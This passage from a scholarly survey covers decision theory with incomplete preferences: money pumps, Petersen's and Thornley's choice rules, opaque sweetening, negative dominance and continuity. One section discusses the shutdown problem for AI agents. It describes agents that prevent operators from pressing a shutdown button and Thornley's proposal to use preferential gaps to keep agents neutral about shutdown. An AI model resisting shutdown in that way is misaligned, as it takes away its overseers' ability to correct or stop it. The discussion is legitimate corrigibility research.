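- Naive choice: at each point, the agent picks an acceptable plan and starts on it, without predicting whether it will carry it through. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, it is opportunistic if the probability of an event never depends on what it plans to do afterwards.
- Sophisticated choice: the agent uses backward induction. When a later choice is open, it solves a separate version of the problem for each option it might take there, and then picks the best solution, a method due to Rabinowicz. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, it is opportunistic without the restriction on probabilities.
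- Resolute choice: the agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out. Such an agent never follows a plan that was worse than another from the start, so Petersen gives no separate proof.

Backward induction with ordinary Strong Maximality is not always enough. In the example with A ≻ B and B ∼ C, suppose the agent can take A or go on to choose between B and C. If it assumes it would choose C, it may go on, because it cannot rank A against C. It then ends up with C, which Strong Maximality excludes when A, B and C are all available.

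The main idea of the proof for naive choice is easiest to see without chance events:

1. At the start, at least one plan survives Strong Maximality, and the agent begins to carry out a surviving plan.
2. As the agent moves through the tree, it only loses alternatives. A plan that survives comparison with a larger set also survives comparison with a smaller one, so the agent's plan still passes the first test at every later point. It passes the second because it survived at the start.
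3. The agent may switch to another plan, but the second test excludes any plan that did not survive at the start. So the agent never ends up with a result worse than another that was available at the start.

With chance events, a plan's value on each utility function is the probability-weighted average of the values of its branches, so replacing a branch with a better one would improve the whole plan. An acceptable plan therefore contains no branch that the agent would prefer to replace on reaching it. Petersen needs the condition on probabilities for naive choice because, without it, changing a branch could change the probability of reaching it.

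Under uncertainty, this guarantee is weaker than it may seem. In the earlier example, law scores 8 for income and 3 for music, the orchestra scores 3 and 8, and law with a raise scores 9 and 3. If the second offer in the sweetening tree comes with probability 1/2, then swapping, and taking the raise if it is offered, has expected scores of 6 and 5.5. She cannot rank this against the legal job's 8 and 3, so she may keep the job, even though swapping could have led to the raise.

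One of Thornley's critics objected that keeping the job is still a mistake, because swapping gives her something better if the offer comes and something she does not consider worse otherwise. Thornley answered that the principle behind this objection leads to cyclic preferences, as Francis and Gustafsson show with three gambles involving the same jobs. Petersen's theorems therefore guarantee only that she will not choose a plan whose overall prospect is worse than another plan's.

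### Conservative choice and sunk costs

At the second offer in the souring tree, the woman refuses A⁻ because of A, which she can no longer have. If she simply faced a choice between A⁻ and B, Thornley's and Petersen's rules would allow her to take either. The choices she is allowed therefore depend on a part of the tree she can no longer reach, which violates decision-tree separability.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy called the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows its adopted plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This policy never requires the agent to choose against a preference, as resolute choice does when preferences are cyclic. Gustafsson instead objects that the reason for the plan disappears.

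Gustafsson uses the last choice in the Precaution Money Pump, where the agent can have the legal job for free or the orchestra place for $100. Suppose she planned from the start to keep the legal job. A plan to pay for the orchestra place was wrong only because she could have had it for free one step earlier. Once she has refused that offer, paying is no longer worse than any option she still has, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about it. Paying would make her earlier refusal look irrational, but she can no longer change that refusal.

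She might try to avoid this conclusion by forward induction, which means assuming that her past choices were rational. Giving up the legal job in the souring tree made sense only if she was going to stay with the orchestra, so she should stay. Gustafsson rejects this too, because he sees no reason why the rationality of her earlier choice should matter to her now.

Thornley replies that agents with incomplete preferences have good reasons to follow his rule, since it protects them from money pumps and never requires them to act against a preference. Gustafsson could answer that these are reasons to adopt the rule at the start, but not to follow it at the second offer. But Thornley does not need to claim that departing from the plan would be irrational. When both remaining options are permissible, the agent has to take one of them, and it can habitually take the one that fits its plan. Gustafsson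 himself says that the Conservative Approach violates separability only if we treat it as a requirement of rationality.

An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore accept separability and still never pay in a money pump. Anyone who accepts every premise in the derivation of precaution must still call the agent's first swap irrational, even though the agent loses nothing by it. But the habit is enough to answer the money-pump argument if the question is how capable agents will behave.

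Alternatively, she could come to prefer the orchestra once she has swapped. Gustafsson thinks this would support the money-pump argument, because if agents have to acquire new preferences to avoid exploitation, something was wrong with their old ones. It therefore matters whether keeping to a plan differs from forming the missing preference.

### An incentive to fill the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps could do better, by its own preferences, if it filled them. They imagine that David and John share a pizza and that each can veto any change of topping. Both like plain cheese least and sausage best. Their utilities for the three toppings in between are:

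| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either, just as the woman prefers A⁺ to A but cannot rank B against either. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize whether each man gives up his veto and set the two probabilities so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same.

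Suppose there is a 2/3 chance that John and David will have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and a 1/3 chance that they will have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Under the contract, David gives up his veto for certain and John gives up his with probability 1/2.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
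| With the contract | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

The contract replaces a 1/3 chance of mushroom with a 1/3 chance of pepperoni, so both men gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They first add both missing preferences with certainty. If this makes the third option more likely than before, they reduce the probability of adding the preference that leads to it. If it makes the third option less likely, they reduce the other probability. At some point in this reduction, the third option has its original probability again.

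They conclude that such gaps are unstable because the agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences until it maximises a utility function. They present this argument as an outline rather than a rigorous proof. The argument assumes that David and John expect the same offers, and that both think ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

Thornley answers that the argument only shows what is wrong with the veto rule. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will never keep the mushroom, so it has nothing to gain from a contract. Petersen's rule deals with the numerical example in a similar way. If the agent can toss a coin, the contract's policy is already one of its available plans and is better than refusing every swap. The agent therefore gets the benefit without changing its preferences.

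Wentworth objected that real agents do not know which offers will come. Thornley replied that an agent can assign probabilities to later offers and treat each swap as a lottery. An agent that does not foresee an offer at all may miss a gain, but it has no incentive to change because it does not know about the gain.

A designer who foresees more than the agent could still fill its gaps in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or the training of an AI system might have the same effect. Thornley grants this, but points out that a designer could also decide to leave the gaps, and that filling them does not always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent is equally likely to face either of two trees, both of which begin with a choice between A and B. In one tree, choosing B would let it get A⁺. In the other, choosing A would let it get B⁺. If the agent takes A with probability p,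 the chance that it misses an improved version of what it took is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. This is the same for every p, so making the agent always choose A, or always choose B, would not reduce it.

### Acting as if the preferences were complete

Wentworth raised a different objection in the discussion of Petersen's article. Once an agent has settled on a plan under Dynamic Strong Maximality, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If so, the rule completes the agent's preferences at the first step.

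Petersen replies that we should look at what the agent could have chosen. If it takes B from a menu of A, A⁺ and B, this does not show that it prefers B to A⁺, because it might take A⁺ the next time. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean it preferred hay.

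Wentworth's point is stronger when one plan covers several choices. Suppose the woman chooses first between the orchestra (B) and the better-paid legal job (A⁺), then between the original legal job (A) and the orchestra, and a coin toss decides which choice counts. Choosing B and then A gives her an even chance of each. Choosing A⁺ and then B gives her an even chance of A⁺ or B, which is better because A⁺ ≻ A. Petersen's rule therefore excludes the first plan. If she chooses the orchestra first, she has to choose it again second, although she cannot rank it against the original legal job and could have taken either if that had been her only choice.

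If finitely many utility functions represent the agent's preferences and the agent can randomise among plans, then every plan the rule permits maximises some weighted average of those functions. This follows from a standard result about linear inequalities. Within any one finite tree that it knows in advance, the agent therefore acts as some expected utility maximiser would. But the weights may differ between trees, or between two encounters with the same tree. A maximiser with a fixed utility function does not vary in this way, so we could detect the difference by observing the agent in several unrelated trees.

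Petersen also proves results about agents that discover new choices as they go along, assuming transitive preferences and no chance events. A discovery can restrict what the agent may do. Suppose the woman turns down A⁺ for B and then learns that she can swap B for A. An extended version of the rule forbids the swap because she could have had A⁺, so she must keep B even though she cannot rank it against A. Discoveries never restrict her like this if they only reveal new routes to the same results. Even when new results appear, she may still choose arbitrarily between results that she cannot rank against each other, as long as she prefers nothing else to any of them.

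If the results fall into separate classes and are ranked only against others in the same class, then according to Petersen the choice always remains arbitrary among at least as many results as there are classes. The woman's preferences probably lack this structure, but the preferences that Thornley wants to give artificial agents have it.

### Gaps and the shutdown of AI agents

Thornley and Petersen want to know whether advanced AI systems must become expected utility maximisers, partly because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to keep such systems from resisting shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem behind this proposal. It concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button and that cares only about the resulting prospects, not about having interfered. Given transitivity, backward induction and a few other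 conditions, such an agent will reliably prevent the button press if it prefers the prospect without it, and reliably cause the press if it prefers the prospect with it.

Indifference between the two prospects would not solve the problem, because any small advantage of staying switched on would break the tie. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. For example, it would prefer three coins to two in a run of five steps, but would have no preference between any five-step run and any two-step run, however many coins each offered. Thornley, Roman, Ziakas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that these preferences are incomplete, so the agent does not maximise the expectation of any real-valued utility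 function.

Gaps alone are not enough. Wentworth observes that an agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, then carry out that plan by stopping its operators from pressing it. Petersen agrees, and explains that Thornley adds further requirements for choice under uncertainty. One is, roughly, that the agent should not mind shifts in probability between trajectories of different lengths.

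Thornley also mentions a problem he has not solved, which is that an agent may not care whether its preferences stay incomplete. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, because with different ones it would make choices it now considers worse. But filling a gap in its preferences need not lead to any such choice. Protection from money pumps therefore removes one incentive for the agent to complete its preferences but does not give it an incentive to keep them incomplete.

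Thorstad also describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where the agents could prolong a run. The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the run's length L, −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l), which is highest when every available length is equally likely. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

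Thorstad objects that this kind of neutrality makes an agent achieve much less. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short run and at most two in a long run. An ordinary agent prolongs the run and gets two, while a neutral agent gets 1.5 on average. If the long run offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Both agents still get the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure does not compare runs of different lengths. The neutral agent loses nothing by its own preferences, so this is not a money pump. The people who wanted the coins get fewer of them, and they have to decide whether an agent that is easier to shut down is worth that loss.

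Thorstad also doubts that the theorem makes such measures necessary. An agent may want to carry on and still stop when asked, as a dog may drop something it would rather eat.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up both completeness and continuity. It models shutdown as part of a game in which an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences. Each option combines an ordinary act with an instruction to shut down or not, and the preferences over acts must not depend on the preferences over instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method that inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents' earlier work to test whether the agents comply. An agent with complete preferences might also comply, so compliance alone is not evidence that an agent has a gap in its preferences.

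## Incomplete preferences between gambles

An agent with preferential gaps has no single utility function whose expected value could rank gambles, so it needs another rule for choosing between them. Philosophers disagree about what that rule should be, even for a single choice with no exploiter and no later offers. Some proposed rules reintroduce the cyclic preferences that money pumps exploit.

### Opaque sweetening

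Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes the pattern of preferences that causes the trouble. Suppose the woman cannot rank law against the orchestra, and a $100 signing bonus on either job does not change this. She does prefer each job with the bonus to the same job without it. A fair coin will decide which job she gets, and she must choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
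| Plain | Law | Orchestra |
| Sweetened | Orchestra + $100 | Law + $100 |

Both gambles give her an even chance of each job, and only the sweetened one adds a bonus, so it seems obvious that she should take it. But if the coin lands heads, the sweetened gamble gives her the orchestra and $100 instead of law, and if it lands tails, it gives her law and $100 instead of the orchestra. She does not prefer the sweetened gamble's result in either case, and she knows this before the coin is tossed.

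The first line of thought relies on stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer gamble A to gamble B if, for every outcome, A is at least as likely as B to give something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome A is more likely to do so. The second relies on the never worse principle, which permits an agent to choose a gamble if no alternative gives a result the agent prefers in any state.

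An agent with a multi-utility representation follows stochastic dominance here. On any utility function u in the set, the sweetened gamble's expected utility is higher by ½[u(law + $100) − u(law)] + ½[u(orchestra + $100) − u(orchestra)]. Both differences are positive on every function, so she prefers the sweetened gamble. Hare leans towards a theory of this kind, called prospectism, which permits an option if it maximises expected utility under some completion of the agent's preferences. Petersen's rule for choosing among plans also compares averages on each utility function, so it gives the same result.

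### The case for comparing state by state

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that decision theory should help us get outcomes we value. If the woman knows that the sweetened gamble will not lead to a better outcome, a theory that forbids the plain one is, in Schoenfield's words, "imposing requirements that transcend what we actually care about".

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend the never worse principle as a natural extension of dominance reasoning. Suppose an envelope contains one of the two jobs, and the woman can take it with or without the bonus. She must take the bonus, because she prefers the result whichever job is inside. These options give the same chances of each result as those in the table above, but Bales and colleagues think she may treat the two cases differently, because in the table she does not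 prefer the sweetened result in any state.

Hare replies that the chooser has a reason to take the sweetened gamble, namely the $100, and knows of no reason to take the plain one. Bales and colleagues answer with an example in which a person's house has burnt down. A charity flips a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box, and the charity also adds a suit to each box. The person cannot rank the vouchers, but strongly prefers a casual voucher with a suit to anything that includes the suit voucher. Both boxes have the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, and only the right box has a dollar. But the left box is the sensible choice, because it is the only one that can contain both the suit and the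 casual voucher.

So we cannot count the parts of an outcome as separate reasons when their value depends on the other parts. This is a good objection to Hare's argument as stated, but it does not affect stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes. The right box does not stochastically dominate the left one, because it has no chance of yielding anything as good as the casual voucher with a suit.

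Francis and Gustafsson also reply to the argument that the never worse principle holds because we may defer to our fully informed selves. Once the woman sees how the coin landed, she will not prefer the sweetened result, so perhaps she need not prefer the sweetened gamble now. But suppose she can choose between a $100 bonus if the coin lands heads and the same bonus if it lands tails. She knows that her informed self will not be indifferent between these bets, but she should still be indifferent now. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, but that is no reason to bet if the terms are bad. Anyone who argues from deference therefore has to explain why we may defer to a future lack of preference in particular.

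### How a strict rule leads to a cycle

The never worse principle only gives permission. A stricter rule requires the agent to prefer a gamble whose result is better in some state and worse in none. It seems just as natural, but it treats unranked results as neutral, so it leads to the cycle in Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles on a wheel with equally likely colours. Here A is law, A⁺ is law with the bonus and B is the orchestra:

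| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green | The strict rule prefers it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A⁺ | B | A | G2, because of red |
| G2 | A | A⁺ | B | G3, because of blue |
| G3 | B | A | A⁺ | G1, because of green |

The strict rule therefore gives G1 ≻ G2 ≻ G3 ≻ G1, a cycle that the upfront pump can exploit. Stochastic dominance avoids the cycle because all three gambles offer the same chances of the same jobs.

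In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody (2019) considers this kind of cycle a decisive objection to the strict rule, but defends a weaker rule that lets the agent choose a gamble if it is sometimes better than every alternative and never worse. At worst, the weaker rule allows the agent to take a loss but does not require it.

Doody's main example supports the state-by-state side. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains which job, and the first envelope also contains the $100. The woman can pay $10 for the first envelope, or she can roll a die for free and get the second envelope on a six and the first on any other number. If she doesn't roll a six, she gets the same job as if she had paid, with $10 more. If she does, she gets the other job, and she cannot rank that result against what she would have got by paying. So rolling has a five-in-six chance of a better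 result and no chance of a worse one. Prospectism nevertheless forbids rolling if she values small sums linearly and independently of the job, because both options give an even chance of each job, and the expected bonus is $90 if she pays and only about $83 if she rolls.

Stochastic dominance alone does not forbid rolling the die, since only rolling can give her the full $100. But stochastic dominance conflicts with Doody's rule in other cases. Adding $1 to every result of G2 makes it stochastically dominate G1, yet G1 is still $99 better on red, and she cannot rank the results on blue and green.

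Francis and Gustafsson object that Doody's reasons for permitting the choice are also reasons for preferring it, which would bring back the strict rule and its cycle. Doody can reply that a reason may be good enough to permit a choice without requiring it. The die example therefore still counts against prospectism, but it has to be weighed against the problems with the never worse principle.

### An argument for stochastic dominance

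Francis and Gustafsson begin their case for the sweetened gamble by arguing that the woman should not care which side of the coin goes with which job. They assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, under which an agent should ignore states in which two gambles have the same result. They also assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, an agent is indifferent to swapping them between equally likely states. The third outcome is no job, which is worse than either job in every respect.

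| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Law | Orchestra | No job |
| Second | No job | Orchestra | Law |
| Third | Orchestra | No job | Law |
| Fourth | Orchestra | Law | No job |

1. The first two gambles differ only in swapping law and no job between red and green. Law is better in every respect, so she is indifferent.
2. The second and third differ only in swapping the orchestra and no job, so she is indifferent again.
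3. The third and fourth differ only in swapping law and no job, so by transitivity she is indifferent between the first and the fourth.
4. The first and fourth have the same result on green. Ignoring it, she is indifferent between law on red with the orchestra on blue, and the reverse.

The same reasoning applies to heads and tails, so in the original choice she is indifferent between the plain gamble and one that gives the orchestra on heads and law on tails. The sweetened gamble is $100 better than this second gamble however the coin lands, so by transitivity she prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

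The third assumption is already a limited form of stochastic dominance, restricted to outcomes that are easy to compare. Someone who rejects it to defend the plain gamble has to give up reasoning from chances alone even in these easy cases, which is a major concession.

Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, reaches a related conclusion, that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it includes a version of the never worse principle. On this version, an agent should not prefer a gamble to one that never does worse. This may happen if both jobs pay $1 more in the second gamble than in the first, $2 more in the third and $3 more in the fourth. She then prefers each gamble to the one before. But the first never does worse than the fourth, because she cannot rank their results on red or blue, and those results are the same on green.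 Under the principle, she should therefore not prefer the fourth to the first.

Doody argues that the money pump against violations of transitivity is more serious than the one against incompleteness. In this example, however, she violates transitivity with a chain of preferences whose ends she cannot rank, not with a cycle. The upfront pump forces her to pay only if we add a principle such as Gustafsson's precaution. The strict rule therefore exposes her to a much better pump than the never worse principle does.

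### Negative dominance

Someone who accepts stochastic dominance can still think that a preference for a gamble has to come from a preference for something it might yield. Negative dominance makes this precise by requiring that an agent who prefers one gamble to another also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state. The principle therefore allows her to prefer the sweetened gamble, because she prefers law with the bonus, which that gamble might yield, to law without the bonus, which the plain gamble might yield.

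Negative dominance is the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lederman (2023) points out in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that every plausible theory for complete preferences satisfies it. If preferences are complete and no outcome of the first gamble is better than any outcome of the second, then every outcome of the second is at least as good as every outcome of the first, so the first gamble is not better. When preferences are incomplete, negative dominance conflicts with independence.

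Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, explains the conflict using the example of Mira, a collector who values matchsticks and marbles linearly and is neutral about risk. In the trade (4, −2), she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. In (−2, 4), she loses two matchsticks and gains four marbles. She cannot rank either trade against keeping what she has. She can also play a game that gives her an even chance of each trade.

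1. A fair bet of four matchsticks is worth nothing to her, and neither is a fair bet of four marbles. By independence, an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as keeping what she has.
2. Adding four marbles to the second result and four matchsticks to the last turns them into (−4, 4) and (4, −4). She prefers this improved gamble to keeping what she has.
3. An even chance of (−4, 4) and (0, 4) always gives four marbles, so it is as good as its average, (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
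4. By independence, the improved gamble is as good as the game, so she prefers the game to keeping what she has.

This violates negative dominance, since she prefers neither possible result of the game to what she has. Lederman finds the preference bizarre. If we offered Mira all three options directly, she could choose any of them. But if we replaced the two trades with a coin toss between them, she would have to choose the toss, although she has no liking for coin tosses.

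Mira's case provides another argument against the never worse principle. Suppose she can take one of two bets on the same coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four marbles on tails. The first bet is worth nothing to her, and the second is worth as much as a free marble. But she plausibly cannot rank the two bets' results on heads or their results on tails, so the principle permits her to take the first bet.

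Lederman proves that negative dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with treating a gamble as equal to its average whenever all its prizes can be ranked against each other. But accepting all three means giving up independence, and Lederman would like an explanation of why independence fails for someone who is neutral about risk.

### Two lives and one coin

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, uses negative dominance to argue against incomplete rankings of value. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life cannot be ranked, even if the artist earns slightly more. A coin flip decides which lives two people, Ann and Ben, will lead.

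| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann artist, Ben banker | Ann banker, Ben artist |
| Second | Ann better-paid artist, Ben artist | Both bankers |

Ben has the same chances in both lotteries, and Ann's chances are better in the second, so the second lottery is better overall by the principle of Personal Good. But if an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, it seems that an outcome with two artists or two bankers cannot be ranked against an outcome with one of each. A small enough raise for Ann does not change this. No outcome of the second lottery is then better than any outcome of the first, so by negative dominance the second lottery is not better. If both principles are true, the two lives must therefore be comparable.

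The argument also works if one of the "lives" is nonexistence, and a version with groups of people covers other gaps between populations. Tarsney and colleagues add that once all outcomes are ranked, Personal Good and a few further principles extend the ranking to all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

They also explain why someone might doubt the two principles. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the principles conflict even if every outcome has a definite total value. In their example, each possible person, if they exist, has a two-in-three chance of a good life under the first lottery and a one-in-three chance under the second. Yet the first lottery is certain to produce a total welfare of −1, and the second +1. So at least one principle has exceptions unrelated to gaps, which makes it less surprising if that principle also fails when there are gaps.

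Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance because of a simpler case. Someone has a job offer with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. They could instead take an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values both pay and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the certain package, which offers more of each. But they might not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes, since one has more holiday and the other more pay. Negative dominance would then forbid them from preferring the certain package to the gamble, even though the reason for that preference is clear.

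This example also shows what is right about negative dominance. Suppose that every reasonable way of trading money against holiday gives the certain package a higher expected utility than the gamble. Each of them must then rank it above at least one of the gamble's two packages, because a number higher than an average is higher than at least one of the numbers averaged, but which package that is depends on the trade-off. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle, which requires only that every admissible way of filling the gaps rank some outcome of the preferred lottery above some outcome of the other. The preference for the certain package satisfies it, and so do the preferences of the woman who scores careers for income and music. The weaker principle keeps most of the appeal of negative dominance, and if we adopt it, nothing in these examples counts against gaps.

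### What this adds to the money pumps

Gustafsson's money pump against incomplete preferences requires a series of offers, foresight, separability and precaution. The argument from negative dominance requires none of these, because it concerns a single choice between two gambles. An agent therefore cannot avoid the problem by sticking to a plan or remembering what they turned down. The argument also applies to claims about what is better for people, where there may be no agent to exploit.

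On the other hand, it does not identify a loss, because the person who takes the certain package gives up a gamble that is worse on average for both pay and holiday. Someone who keeps negative dominance and gives up independence need not lose money either. In the simplest case, Mira prefers one bundle to another only if it has at least as many of each object and more of one. Every preference that Lederman's principles then require is consistent with maximising the expected total number of objects. If Mira has no other preferences between gambles, money pumps that exploit a finite list of strict preferences cannot make her pay.

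The argument therefore supports completeness only for someone who finds negative dominance and the principles used with it more convincing than the existence of gaps. Lederman regards Mira's case as some evidence for completeness, but not strong evidence, because the ranking of outcomes may be more basic than the ranking of gambles and need not change to make the ranking of gambles simpler. Lederman also doubts that rationality could require complete preferences if value has gaps. If Mira knows that neither of two bundles is better for her and that they are not equally good, it is hard to see what reason we could give her to prefer one.

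## Whether violating continuity can be exploited

Gustafsson argues for completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps in which the agent is certain to lose. He has no such pump for continuity. Nobody can build one from a finite series of offers, because in any finite decision tree an agent who violates only continuity never pays for what they could have kept for free.

### Immunity in finite decision trees

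An agent whose preferences are complete, transitive, and satisfy strong independence (the version of the axiom for weak preferences) will carry out a plan they rank at least as high as every other plan available at the start. This result assumes that the decision tree has finitely many choice points and chance events, each with finitely many branches. It also assumes that the agent knows the tree and the probabilities, uses backward induction, and has the same preferences throughout.

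The proof starts at the ends of the tree and works backwards.

1. At an end point there is only one plan, so the claim holds.
2. At a chance event, suppose the claim holds on every branch. Take any rival plan and replace what it prescribes on one branch with what the agent would do there. The agent ranks the new branch at least as high as the old one, so by strong independence they rank the whole plan at least as high as before. After we do this for every branch, the rival has turned into the agent's own plan. By transitivity, the agent ranks their own plan at least as high as the original rival.
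3. At a choice point, suppose the claim holds after every option. By completeness and transitivity, at least one option leads to a prospect that the agent ranks as high as any other, and they take such an option. A rival plan starts with some option and then does no better than the agent would do after it. By transitivity, it does no better than the agent's own plan.

Because the tree is finite, these steps eventually reach the start. In a money pump, the agent can plan to refuse every offer and keep X. If they prefer X to X⁻, they cannot end up following a plan that gives them X⁻, because that would require ranking X⁻ at least as high as X.

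The proof doesn't use continuity, but it needs strong independence because the ordinary independence axiom covers only strict preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain week in Cardiff and a certain week in Bangkok. When there is any risk of getting no holiday, they prefer the prospect with the higher total chance of a holiday and break ties by the higher chance of Cardiff. They satisfy the ordinary axiom. But if they have a 90 per cent chance of Cardiff and can swap it for Bangkok after winning, they may swap, because they are then indifferent between the two. Swapping gives them a 90 per cent chance of Bangkok overall, which they like less than a 90 per cent chance of Cardiff.

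We can check the result on the survival-first agent, who refuses any risk of death for a second candy bar. An exploiter tries the scheme that works against agents who violate independence. The agent holds a ticket that gives one candy bar if a die shows 5 or 6. If it shows 1 to 4, the ticket becomes a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of two bars and a 1 per cent chance of death. Before the roll, the agent may agree to give up a tenth of a bar from any winnings to make the exploiter leave. If the agent refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, the agent may swap the gamble for one bar.

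| Plan | Chance of survival | Expected bars |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 99.33% | 1.65 |
| Pay | 99.33% | 1.55 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap | 100% | 1 |

The agent foresees that they would swap after a roll of 1 to 4. They refuse to pay to prevent the swap, because it removes the risk of death, and they end up with the plan they like best. An agent who violates independence pays to prevent a swap they would later want to make, but the survival-first agent wants the swap both before and after the roll.

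Gustafsson mentions a similar ranking, which he calls stochastic leximin. It favours the prospect with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, breaks ties by the chance of the next-worst outcome, and so on. He notes that it satisfies the other three axioms and that no money pump can lead an agent who follows it to a sure loss. When the only possible outcomes are death, one bar and two bars, it ranks every pair of prospects the same way the survival-first agent does.

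### Paying a dollar for one chance in a billion

Gustafsson instead offers two arguments that he describes as almost money pumps. They cover the two ways of violating continuity that remain once we assume the other axioms.

In the optimist's case, let C be the agent's present life, B the same life with $2 more, and A eternal bliss. The agent prefers ApC to B for every p above 0. They prefer B to their present life with $1 more, so by transitivity they prefer ApC to that too. If they have the extra dollar, they will therefore give it up for any chance of bliss, however small.

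If the chance is one in a billion, the exploiter takes the dollar and almost certainly gives nothing in return. The agent still pays the dollar if the exploiter cuts the chance to one in a trillion. If no sum of money outweighs any chance of bliss for the agent, the agent will also buy more tickets. If the first ticket gives one chance in a billion and each later ticket gives half the chance of the one before, the agent will pay $1,000 for 1,000 tickets that together give less than one chance in 500 million of bliss.

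The pessimist's case is the reverse. Let A be two candy bars, B one bar and C death, and suppose the survival-first agent holds a gamble that gives two bars with a one-in-a-billion risk of death. They prefer one and a half bars for certain to one bar, and one bar to the gamble, so they give up half a bar to remove the risk. They would give up the same half bar to remove a risk of one in a trillion.

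Each case involves only one choice, so the argument does not need foresight or decision-tree separability, and the agent cannot escape by sticking to a plan. It does assume the following:

- Completeness, which excludes agents who violate continuity only because of a preferential gap.
- Transitivity and independence, which exclude agents who are indifferent between B and some gamble on A and C but still violate continuity.
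- Souring continuity and the corresponding principle for sweetenings, which ensure that the agent will pay some fixed amount.
- The possibility of both offers. The exploiter must really be able to provide the chance of bliss or remove the risk of death.
- The premise that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation.
- A new requirement of rationality, because neither agent is certain to lose.

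### Limit unexploitability

Gustafsson calls the new requirement the principle of limit unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows what decision problem they face, would keep X if they refused all offers, and prefers X to X⁻, which is worse by a fixed amount. The principle forbids them to follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to leave them with X⁻. Gustafsson grants that this may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses, but still finds it compelling.

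A nearly certain loss is not usually a sign of irrationality. A homeowner who pays $100 to insure against a one-in-10,000 risk of fire will almost certainly get nothing for the money. In an ordinary money pump, the agent ends up worse off than they could have been, whatever happens, whereas the optimist may get eternal bliss and the pessimist may avoid death. By the immunity result, each has also chosen the plan they like best, so, unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, they cannot be criticised for defeating their own aims.

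The words "arbitrarily likely" are a further problem. Any actual offer has a specific chance of bliss, and an expected utility maximiser who values bliss highly enough would accept that offer too. The optimist differs only in being willing to pay the same dollar whatever the chance. The other money-pump arguments need just one possible situation in which the agent's preferences force a loss, but no such situation exists here.

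Gustafsson considers the objection that paying is reasonable if the agent prefers A to C by an infinite amount. He replies that such an agent would pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of A, which seems fanatical. But he adds in a note that infinite differences in preference might justify this behaviour. He therefore finds the argument compelling when the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference. This concession seems to me to give up most of the argument, because the continuity axiom is about whether rational preferences can contain infinite differences.

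### Larger prizes for smaller chances

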